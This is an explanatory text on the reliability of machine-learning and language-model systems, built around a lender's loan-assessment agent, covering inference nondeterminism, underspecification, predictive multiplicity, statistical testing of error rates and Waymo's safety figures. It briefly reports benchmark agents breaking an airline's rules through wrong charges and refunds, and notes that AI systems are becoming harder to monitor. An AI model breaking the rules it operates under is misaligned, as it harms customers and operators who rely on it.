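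The order of the additions changes because of how servers divide work. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, since this uses its graphics processors (GPUs) much more efficiently. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the program splits the sum between two processor cores, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive at the same time, the program has enough work to give each core whole requests, so one core computes the entire sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two sums are equal in ordinary arithmetic but may differ after rounding.

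Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason language models on servers give varying results at temperature zero. Horace He repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against many engineers' explanation that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work. A server that received the same set of requests would also return the same answers. But each user sends only one of those requests and doesn't control the others, so the output can depend on how busy the server is.

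To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this split was harmless. But each new token depends on the text before it, and later splits brought the number of versions to 80.

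The remedy was to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

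Later work has reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference but not eliminated it. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed a deterministic answer cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56%, because all 11 requests had to use the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues kept most of the fast kernels and padded each batch to a constant size while the model was generating text. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant kernels.

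These methods also do not always guarantee identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference as a property of the whole system: for the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state (which includes the seed), every run must produce scores that match to the last bit. Besides batch size, a server may vary how it splits a long prompt into pieces and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request. When Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and its main open-source rival, vLLM, every configuration but one passed all the tests on a Llama model. On a Gemma model, every configuration failed some comparisons in every kind of test. A mismatch in the scores may not change the text, but it means that the server cannot guarantee the same result every time. Their own system, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof and matched in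 all 5,488 comparisons, though it is still slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

### Number formats and hardware

Two servers may produce different results even if each always adds in the same order. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats. BF16, which is common for language models, stores 7 binary digits of precision, while FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23.

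The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model tested on competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, neither varied at all. The test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is a difference of about three problems. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the deviation was about 1 point, but more than 90% of the model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Individual answers can therefore vary a lot even when the average score is stable.

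Computing in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, which few operators would accept for everyday use. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This method was nearly as stable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tested the effect of changing only a model's number format, as might happen if the original ran in BF16 and an auditor's copy runs in FP16. Between 49% and 100% of answers differed, depending on the model and the task. Rounding errors were present in every answer, but they changed the text only where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. In one experiment, 59 of 100 answers diverged, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 at the point of divergence.

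How much this matters depends on the task. With one small Qwen model, changing the format changed whether the answer was correct on 19% of school mathematics problems. When the same model wrote short programs, only 26.2% of its answers were identical in both formats, but in 97.6% of cases both versions passed their tests or both failed. The models in both studies are small by current standards. Larger ones may have near-ties more often or less often, but rounding can break a near-tie in a model of any size.

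### Agents, tools and live data

Small differences have more opportunities to grow in an agent, because each action affects what the agent sees next. If two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each of 100 independent steps, the chance that they diverge somewhere is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same coding agent usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then often pursued different solutions. An agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

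Results can also vary because the agent relies on external data and services. The lender's agent might query a credit reference agency on Monday and find a missed payment that the agency has removed by Tuesday. A request for bank data might time out on one run, so the agent carries on without it. To reproduce these runs, the lender would need to repeat the model's arithmetic exactly, and would also need to have stored every tool's replies and feed them back in the same order.

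*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in real business software, found that scores varied most on tasks that span several applications, which involve more decisions where runs can diverge. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks repeatedly with several recent models and found that the outcome varied on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. The 46% figure is uncertain, because separate runs of that model on the full set of 87 tasks, from which the 50 were drawn, gave 25%.

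Two runs can also reach the same result in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from the consistency of its actions and resource use. It gives the example of an agent that answers a request with three tool calls in one run and 47 in another. That difference matters if the lender pays for each credit check, or if each check is recorded on the applicant's credit file, even when the recommendation is the same.

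### Why training twice gives two models

With its parameters fixed, the lender's default model gives stable scores, so the randomness comes from training. Before training, software sets a network's parameters to small random numbers. It can't give them all the same value, because units in a layer that start out identical would receive identical corrections and never learn different things. The software then goes through the records in a shuffled order, in small batches, and adjusts the parameters after each batch. Two runs with different seeds start with different parameters and process the records in different orders. Since many settings of the parameters fit the records about equally well, the runs can also end with different parameters.

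A model with two parameters is enough to show this. Suppose that, in the lender's records, everyone on a short contract had an irregular income and nobody else did. The model adds w₁ points of risk for a short contract and w₂ for an irregular income, and the right total for someone with both is 1 point. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the records. Because the two columns of data are identical, training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between the weights never changes. A run that starts with weights of 0.6 and 0 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, while one that starts with 0 and 0.6 ends with 0.2 and 0.8.

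The two models give the same results for every past applicant, including any the lender set aside for testing. Then a salesperson applies who has a permanent job but is paid on commission. The first model adds 0.2 points of risk for the irregular income, and the second adds 0.8. The lender could not have determined from its records which was right.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Testing on that held-out data cannot distinguish between the models, although they may behave very differently on other data. To find out how common this is, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network,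 changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on photographs severely corrupted in various ways.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which models would do better on pixelated ones. A larger network with much more pretraining was more accurate on all the images, but its accuracy also varied far more on some corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

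D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models for practical use. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions varied in accuracy on some skin types, although chance could explain most of this variation because some of the groups were small. The researchers also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether two sentences were similar. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer could therefore get a strongly or weakly stereotyped model by chance and be unable to tell which from the main score.

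Underspecification differs from the problem with the chest X-rays, where recognising the hospital raised the test score, so most training runs can be expected to learn that shortcut. With underspecification, a model can score equally well with or without the shortcut. One run may therefore learn it while another does not, and testing the second model would not show whether the first relies on it.

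Validation therefore covers one trained model, not the training procedure that produced it. D'Amour and colleagues likewise regard stress test results as applying to a particular set of saved parameters, not to an architecture or a learning algorithm. If the lender retrains with the same code and records but a new seed, the old findings about seasonal workers may no longer hold, even if the AUC is again 0.75. The validation file needs to identify the exact parameters it covers. Evidence about the training procedure would require training several models and testing each one.

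Fixing the seed lets a validator train the same model again and confirm where it came from, as long as the hardware and software also add numbers in the same order. But the choice of seed is still arbitrary. The salesperson would get the same score every time, even though another seed would have given a different one. Averaging the predictions of many models reduces the influence of any one seed but makes the system harder to inspect. A more direct remedy is to decide how the model should treat people like the salesperson, then test for that or collect records that settle the question.

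### Predictive multiplicity and the Rashomon set

Disagreement between equally good models matters most when a decision about a person depends on it. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, set out to count the people affected. They start with the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Let H be a class of models, such as all linear classifiers, and let R(h) be the share of cases that model h gets wrong. If h₀ is the best model in the class and ε is a small tolerance, the set is

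S_ε(h₀) = { h ∈ H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

Other researchers call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title in 2001 to describe models that fit equally well but explain the data differently. Predictive multiplicity is the narrower case in which models in the set disagree about individual people. (A large Rashomon set may also include models simple enough for a person to follow.)

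Marx and colleagues measure predictive multiplicity in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the organisation replaced h₀ with a single other model from the set. For n people with features x₁ to x_n, and with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

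ambiguity = (1/n) Σ_i max over h in S_ε of 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

discrepancy = max over h in S_ε of (1/n) Σ_i 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

For ambiguity, the search may pick a different rival model for each person, so it is never smaller than discrepancy. Their simplest example translates easily into loans. Take 100 past applicants in four groups of 25, where those with exactly one of two features repaid and all the others defaulted. No linear classifier can fit this pattern, and four of them tie for the best result:

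| Applicants | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| First feature only | Repaid | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Second feature only | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Both features | Defaulted | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model is wrong about one group and therefore 75% accurate. Any two models disagree about 50 applicants, so the discrepancy is 50%. Whichever model the lender uses, every applicant would get the opposite decision from at least one other model, so the ambiguity is 100%.

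The more accurate the models are, the less they can disagree. Two models that give yes-or-no answers disagree about a person only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. Since R(h) is at most R(h₀) + ε, the discrepancy is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. In the example, this limit is 2 × 0.25 + 0, or 50%, and the models reach it. If the best model were wrong about 5% of people and the tolerance were 1 percentage point, switching models could change at most 11% of decisions.

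Marx and colleagues also analysed data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave more than 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which near-best model was used. These are worst-case figures because the method searches for the models that disagree most, so retraining with a new seed would usually change fewer decisions. But the figures show how many predictions cannot be justified by accuracy alone.

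A lender that sets prices from predicted risk needs a different version of the measure, because predicted risks of 3% and 6% may both lead to approval but imply very different losses. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts the people whose predicted risk changes by at least a chosen amount, such as 3 percentage points. As a safeguard, a lender could refer every applicant with conflicting predictions to staff. The share of applicants referred would equal the ambiguity, so this might be practical if the ambiguity were 5% but probably not if it were 44%.

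Predictive multiplicity also weakens the explanations that applicants receive. A lender might tell a refused applicant to reduce their debt, when an equally accurate model would have approved them already. An explanation that mentions only the debt is accurate for the model the lender used, but it makes the decision seem more inevitable than it was. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose outcome depends on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

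### Determinism and predictability

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if someone who has seen how it handles some inputs can foresee how it will handle others. Neither property guarantees the other. Programs that scramble passwords are deterministic, but changing one letter of the password changes the whole result. A fair die is non-deterministic, but a casino can predict its average roll over a year very well.

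A language model at temperature zero can be deterministic and still hard to predict. Suppose a lender uses one to assess applications, and for one applicant "approve" scores 2.00 and "refer" scores 1.99. A deterministic server will return "approve" however often the lender sends the same application. But if the applicant writes "I work at a hotel in summer" instead of "In summer I work at a hotel", and this shifts the scores by 0.02 in favour of "refer", the server will return "refer" every time. A tester who repeats only the first wording, even 1,000 times, will not discover that the recommendation depends on the wording.

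In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested how much determinism helps. They ran three small agents on tasks in desktop software, first with ordinary sampling and then at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference. Two agents became more reliable and one became less so. None became consistent, presumably because the desktop could still vary slightly between runs. When they made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61% to 56%. Another model, Kimi, had been inconsistent from the start, and its share hardly changed.

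Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, GPT-5's share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. They took the details from the tests' grading scripts, which real users do not have, so the gain in practice may be smaller. The result still suggests that some of the apparent randomness came from ambiguous requests. If the lender tells its agent to "check the applicant's income", one run may use gross pay and another net pay. Setting the temperature to zero might make the agent choose the same interpretation each time, but that interpretation could be wrong.

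Determinism can make errors more damaging. Suppose that in the first example, where "approve" had a probability of 0.62, the right answer for a certain type of seasonal worker was "refer". At a temperature of 1, the agent would wrongly approve about 62% of applicants in exactly that position, while at a temperature of 0 it would wrongly approve all of them. Running the agent several times on the same application and comparing the answers could reveal the uncertainty at a temperature of 1, but not at 0.

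### Would a limit on the error rate be enough?

Some engineers would reply that repeatability matters much less than a low and well-established error rate. Human underwriters don't reach identical decisions on different days, and banks still employ them. If the lender knew that its agent made a serious mistake in at most one application in 1,000, it could estimate its losses and set money aside, even if the agent worded its reports differently each time. Du and colleagues' programming results support this view, since most of the differences in text left the outcome unchanged. The argument is largely right about the lender's total losses. Paying a third more for computing to give every summary identical wording would be a poor use of money.

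But a limit on the error rate applies to a whole group of decisions, and some parts of risk control concern a single decision. In an audit, someone has to confirm that the recorded system produced the recorded decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. Du and colleagues point out that an auditor's copy of a model may fail to reproduce the logged text merely because it uses a different number format. The auditor would then have to work out whether the mismatch came from rounding or from tampering with the log.

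Incident investigation depends on repetition even more. To find out why the agent treated summer wages as a year-round income, an engineer would change one thing at a time, such as the layout of the bank statement, and see whether the mistake disappeared. If the mistake comes and goes even when nothing is changed, a single comparison proves very little. Qin and colleagues note that an operator may be unable to reproduce a request without the same server load and stored results as when it first ran. A deterministic mode has to be on when the agent makes the original decision, because switching it on afterwards may add the numbers in a different order and produce a different answer.

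Keeping good records is cheaper and achieves part of the same purpose. The lender can store the prompt, the tool replies, the seed, the output and the exact versions of the model and software. These records show what happened even if nobody can reproduce it. An investigator can also feed the recorded text back through the model and check whether each recorded token ranked at or near the top of the model's predictions. If a token ranked far down at temperature zero, rounding is unlikely to explain it. A lender that rents its model would need the supplier to keep the old version available.

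If a loan applicant appeals a decision, running a deterministic agent again on the same case would repeat any mistake, so a person or a separate method needs to reconsider the case. But a decision that changes on each attempt is also hard to defend. If an applicant who should be refused has a 10% chance of approval on each independent attempt, applying ten times gives them a 65% chance of at least one approval, while an applicant in the same position who applies once has a 10% chance. The lender can prevent this by keeping the first decision until the facts change, which gives applicants a stable result without requiring the model to be deterministic.

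## How much testing a random and opaque system needs

The lender cannot rule out faults by inspecting its agent, because the agent is opaque, or rely on testing each case once, because the agent is non-deterministic. The lender has to run the agent on a sample of applications, count the mistakes and estimate how often the agent would make them in use. The strength of a claim such as "at most one serious mistake in 1,000 applications" depends on the sample size.

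### Trials without a failure

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake with probability p on each application, and one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it handles n applications without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. The lender wants n to be large enough that an agent with an error rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

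n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, n is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 applications. For p = 0.000001, it is about 3 million. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p, and a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials.

Engineers call this 95% confidence because the test would catch an agent at or above the limit at least 95% of the time. The chance that an agent that passes is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the lender knew about the agent beforehand.

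Each trial has to use a new application, drawn at random from the kind the agent will receive. Running one application 2,995 times would measure the error rate for only that application. Someone also has to work out the right answer for each one. If that takes 20 minutes, 2,995 trials need about 1,000 hours of work, and 3 million need a million hours.

An agent whose true error rate is below the limit can still fail the test. At a rate of one in 2,000, it would get through 2,995 applications without a mistake only 22% of the time, and at one in 10,000, it would do so 74% of the time. The lender could allow one mistake, but it would then need about 4,740 applications for the same confidence, and it would have to choose that rule before seeing any results. If the lender repairs a fault and reruns the same applications, a clean result is good evidence that the repair worked but much weaker evidence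 that the agent has no other faults.

### Error bars on a test score

Most evaluations of language models report a score, such as the share of questions answered correctly. The standard error measures how much that score would typically vary if the tester drew a new set of questions. For a share s of n independent questions, it is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

If an agent handles 90% of 500 applications correctly, its score has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 87.4% to 92.6%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended reporting the standard error beside every score, which few developers did at the time.

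The formula fails for a perfect score. If the agent handles all 300 applications correctly, the standard error is zero, which would imply that the tester knows the error rate exactly. But the failure-free calculation shows that the rate could still be as high as 1%.

Related test items also make the simple formula too optimistic. Suppose the lender's 500 test cases are five questions about each of 100 bank statements. An agent that misreads a statement will probably get several of its questions wrong. If the five always succeeded or failed together, the lender would really have 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 3.0 points instead of 1.3. Real cases usually lie somewhere between these extremes, and the clustered standard error allows for this:

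SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here s_ic is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. The added term is positive when answers to questions in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. Miller calculated the standard error with and without this term for Anthropic's models. Adding it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages. On a third test, the standard error hardly changed.

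Running each question several times helps, but only up to a point. Let x be the agent's success rate on a question, σ² the variance between its attempts at that question, and K the number of attempts. The variance of the overall score is

[ Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ] / n

In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More attempts can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because only new questions reduce the part that comes from the choice of questions, Var(x).

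Setting the temperature to zero does not avoid this problem. If that made every answer fully repeatable, the model would get each question in the example either always right or always wrong, and Var(x) would rise to 1/4. This equals the total variance with one attempt per question at the original temperature, but repeating the questions could no longer reduce it.

To compare two versions of its agent, the lender should give both the same applications and analyse the difference in scores on each one. Difficult applications tend to be difficult for both versions, so much of the variation cancels out. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula implies that this halves the variance of the estimated difference. Small gaps between published scores deserve suspicion. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that two test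 scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Success on every attempt

A customer service agent has to handle the same request correctly for one customer after another. If it succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. A different score, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success, which suits work where a person or program can pick out the good answer. The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle. The agent must talk to the customer, follow the company's policy and use software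 tools to change the company's records. The test compares the final database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine successes in ten attempts, 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight avoid the failure, so the estimate is 0.20. This is well below 0.43, but an agent with a true success rate of 90% will sometimes succeed ten times out of ten and get an estimate of 1. Over many tasks, the estimates average out to 0.43.

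GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, so it must have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A lender's agent with an average success rate of 90% might succeed 90% of the time on every application, which would give a pass^8 of 43%. Or it might always succeed on nine applications in ten and always fail on the tenth, which would give a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, provided that staff can recognise the applications it gets wrong.

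Researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), for example, uses it to test a method for training agents. The broadest recent study of repeated attempts is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and others at Princeton. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid 2026. The tasks were 165 general assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

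Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed that setting. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random with probability 0.2. For each task, they measured outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. This measure is separate from accuracy, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

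Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but many were sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Recent models improved more in other ways. Their stated confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke the airline's rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common remaining violations.

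The τ-bench results are imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, five attempts at each task give a standard error between 3.5 points, if all 130 attempts are independent, and 7.8 points, if attempts at the same task always agree. Small differences between two models on this test therefore mean little, although the trend across 15 models is more convincing. Each benchmark also used only one kind of agent software, and a different design might be more consistent. Even so, a lender should not assume that a newer model with a higher average score will give the same applicant the same result more often. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

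### The limit for life-critical software

A lender can tolerate one serious mistake in 1,000 applications, but an aircraft's flight control software needs a far lower failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that testing could not establish such a rate. Its example is a system with a 10^−9 probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure is 10^10 hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years. Demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long, even if no failures occurred.

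Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One is to repair faults as testing finds them, then extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, repairs had reduced one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that very reliable versions fail independently is no easier than testing the whole system. If each version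 fails once in 100,000 hours and pairs fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as independence implies, but a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how far a clean record supports a prediction. Suppose that, before testing, an engineer regards every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

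∫ t·e^(−λt)·e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. If s equals t, the answer is one half. On this evidence alone, 1,000 clean hours give only an even chance of another 1,000.

Measurement can still be worthwhile for less demanding systems. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates when a system makes few decisions in use and each decision can be tested quickly. The lender's agent is closer to this case than to a flight controller, since the lender can run thousands of past applications in parallel, although someone still has to check the answers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case. He adds that safety standards are unlikely to require it because it is not practical everywhere. Engineers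 who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

### Self-driving cars

Human drivers make a demanding benchmark because they rarely kill anyone on a given mile. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety against benchmarks of this kind:

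| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

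The first row uses the same formula as the lender's test, with miles in place of applications. The figures in the second row are much larger because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, whatever the rate is. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years for the smallest figure in the deaths column and about 500 years for the largest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough to release.

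Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for humans, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, with about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Both reductions are far too large to be due to chance, and are easier to detect than the 20% improvement in the table.

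The evidence on deaths alone is still limited. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure, and reaching that figure would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Results for single cities can also look stronger than they are. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, a reduction of 100%, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

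The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo chose the methods, although it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and released the underlying data. Police records miss many human crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards using an uncertain national estimate. The benchmark excludes motorways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. These weaknesses could not plausibly explain a gap of 82% on the streets where the cars operate, but they limit what we can infer from the figures about other places.

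Waymo's record is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's statistics. Its cars have now driven enough to show a clear benefit for injuries, but not yet for deaths. The improvement for injuries is far larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's table, and the cars have covered more than the 161 million miles listed there. This evidence came from cars already carrying passengers. Waymo treats the crash data as a check after release and says that they do not establish whether the cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement before releasing each version of the software, using simulations, other tests and a written safety argument.

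### How much earlier evidence helps

Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only a car's mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among system safety engineers, a researcher objects that nobody would build a car without taking many precautions first. The researcher argues that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

Suppose the lender's agent either never makes a certain mistake or makes it once in 1,000 applications, and the lender wants to be 95% sure that it never does. If the lender initially considers the two equally likely, it needs 2,943 trials without the mistake. If earlier evidence has already made it 90% sure that the agent never makes the mistake, it needs only 747. Such evidence often comes from inspecting the design, so an opaque system often needs a larger test. But a lender that is 90% sure without good reason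 will stop testing too early.

### When the calculation does not apply

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of seasonal workers' applications and on 0.01% of the rest. If seasonal workers make up 2% of the test sample, the overall error rate is 0.03%, and the agent has about a 41% chance of passing the test of 2,995 applications. If they make up 20% of real applicants, the error rate in use is 0.21%, twice the limit. A larger sample with the same mix would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.03% rate. Monitoring the agent's actions and reasoning in use might catch mistakes that such a test misses, but several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

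Failures also have to be independent. Suppose the lender runs all 2,995 applications in one afternoon, and the agent relies on a data feed that sends wrong incomes on one day in 100. The test has a 99% chance of falling on a day when the feed is correct and missing the fault. Yet over a year the fault would spoil 1% of all applications, ten times the limit. Spreading the same number of applications over many days would make the test more likely to include a day when the feed is wrong.

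Checks on the agent can fail together too. Suppose a second agent reviews the first, and each misses one forged bank statement in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss about one forgery in 10,000. But if both run on the same supplier's model, they may well miss the same forgeries, and the combined rate could be close to one in 100. The lender would have to test the pair together to find out.

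Finally, the evidence applies to the version the lender tested. Suppose the supplier updates the model every month and the lender has time to check 1,000 applications between updates. Even if it finds no mistakes, the lender can show with 95% confidence only that each version's error rate is below 0.3%. It can claim more if it has grounds to carry over results from earlier versions. A new template for refusal letters probably does not affect the evidence about income calculations, but a new underlying model may. Waymo's total mileage also combines successive software releases, so it is strong evidence about the current one only if the changes between them did not make the software less safe. When engineers can read the software, they can often trace which functions a change affects and retest only those. With an opaque model, the lender cannot easily tell which of its old results still hold.

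## How performance changes after a system is put into use

A model's parameters do not wear out, so if a model starts to make more mistakes and nobody has retrained it, something around it must have changed, perhaps the applicants, the economy or the software that runs it.

### Ways a validated system changes

Let x stand for the facts about an applicant and y for the outcome, default or repayment. The lender's data follow a joint distribution, which has two parts:

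P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

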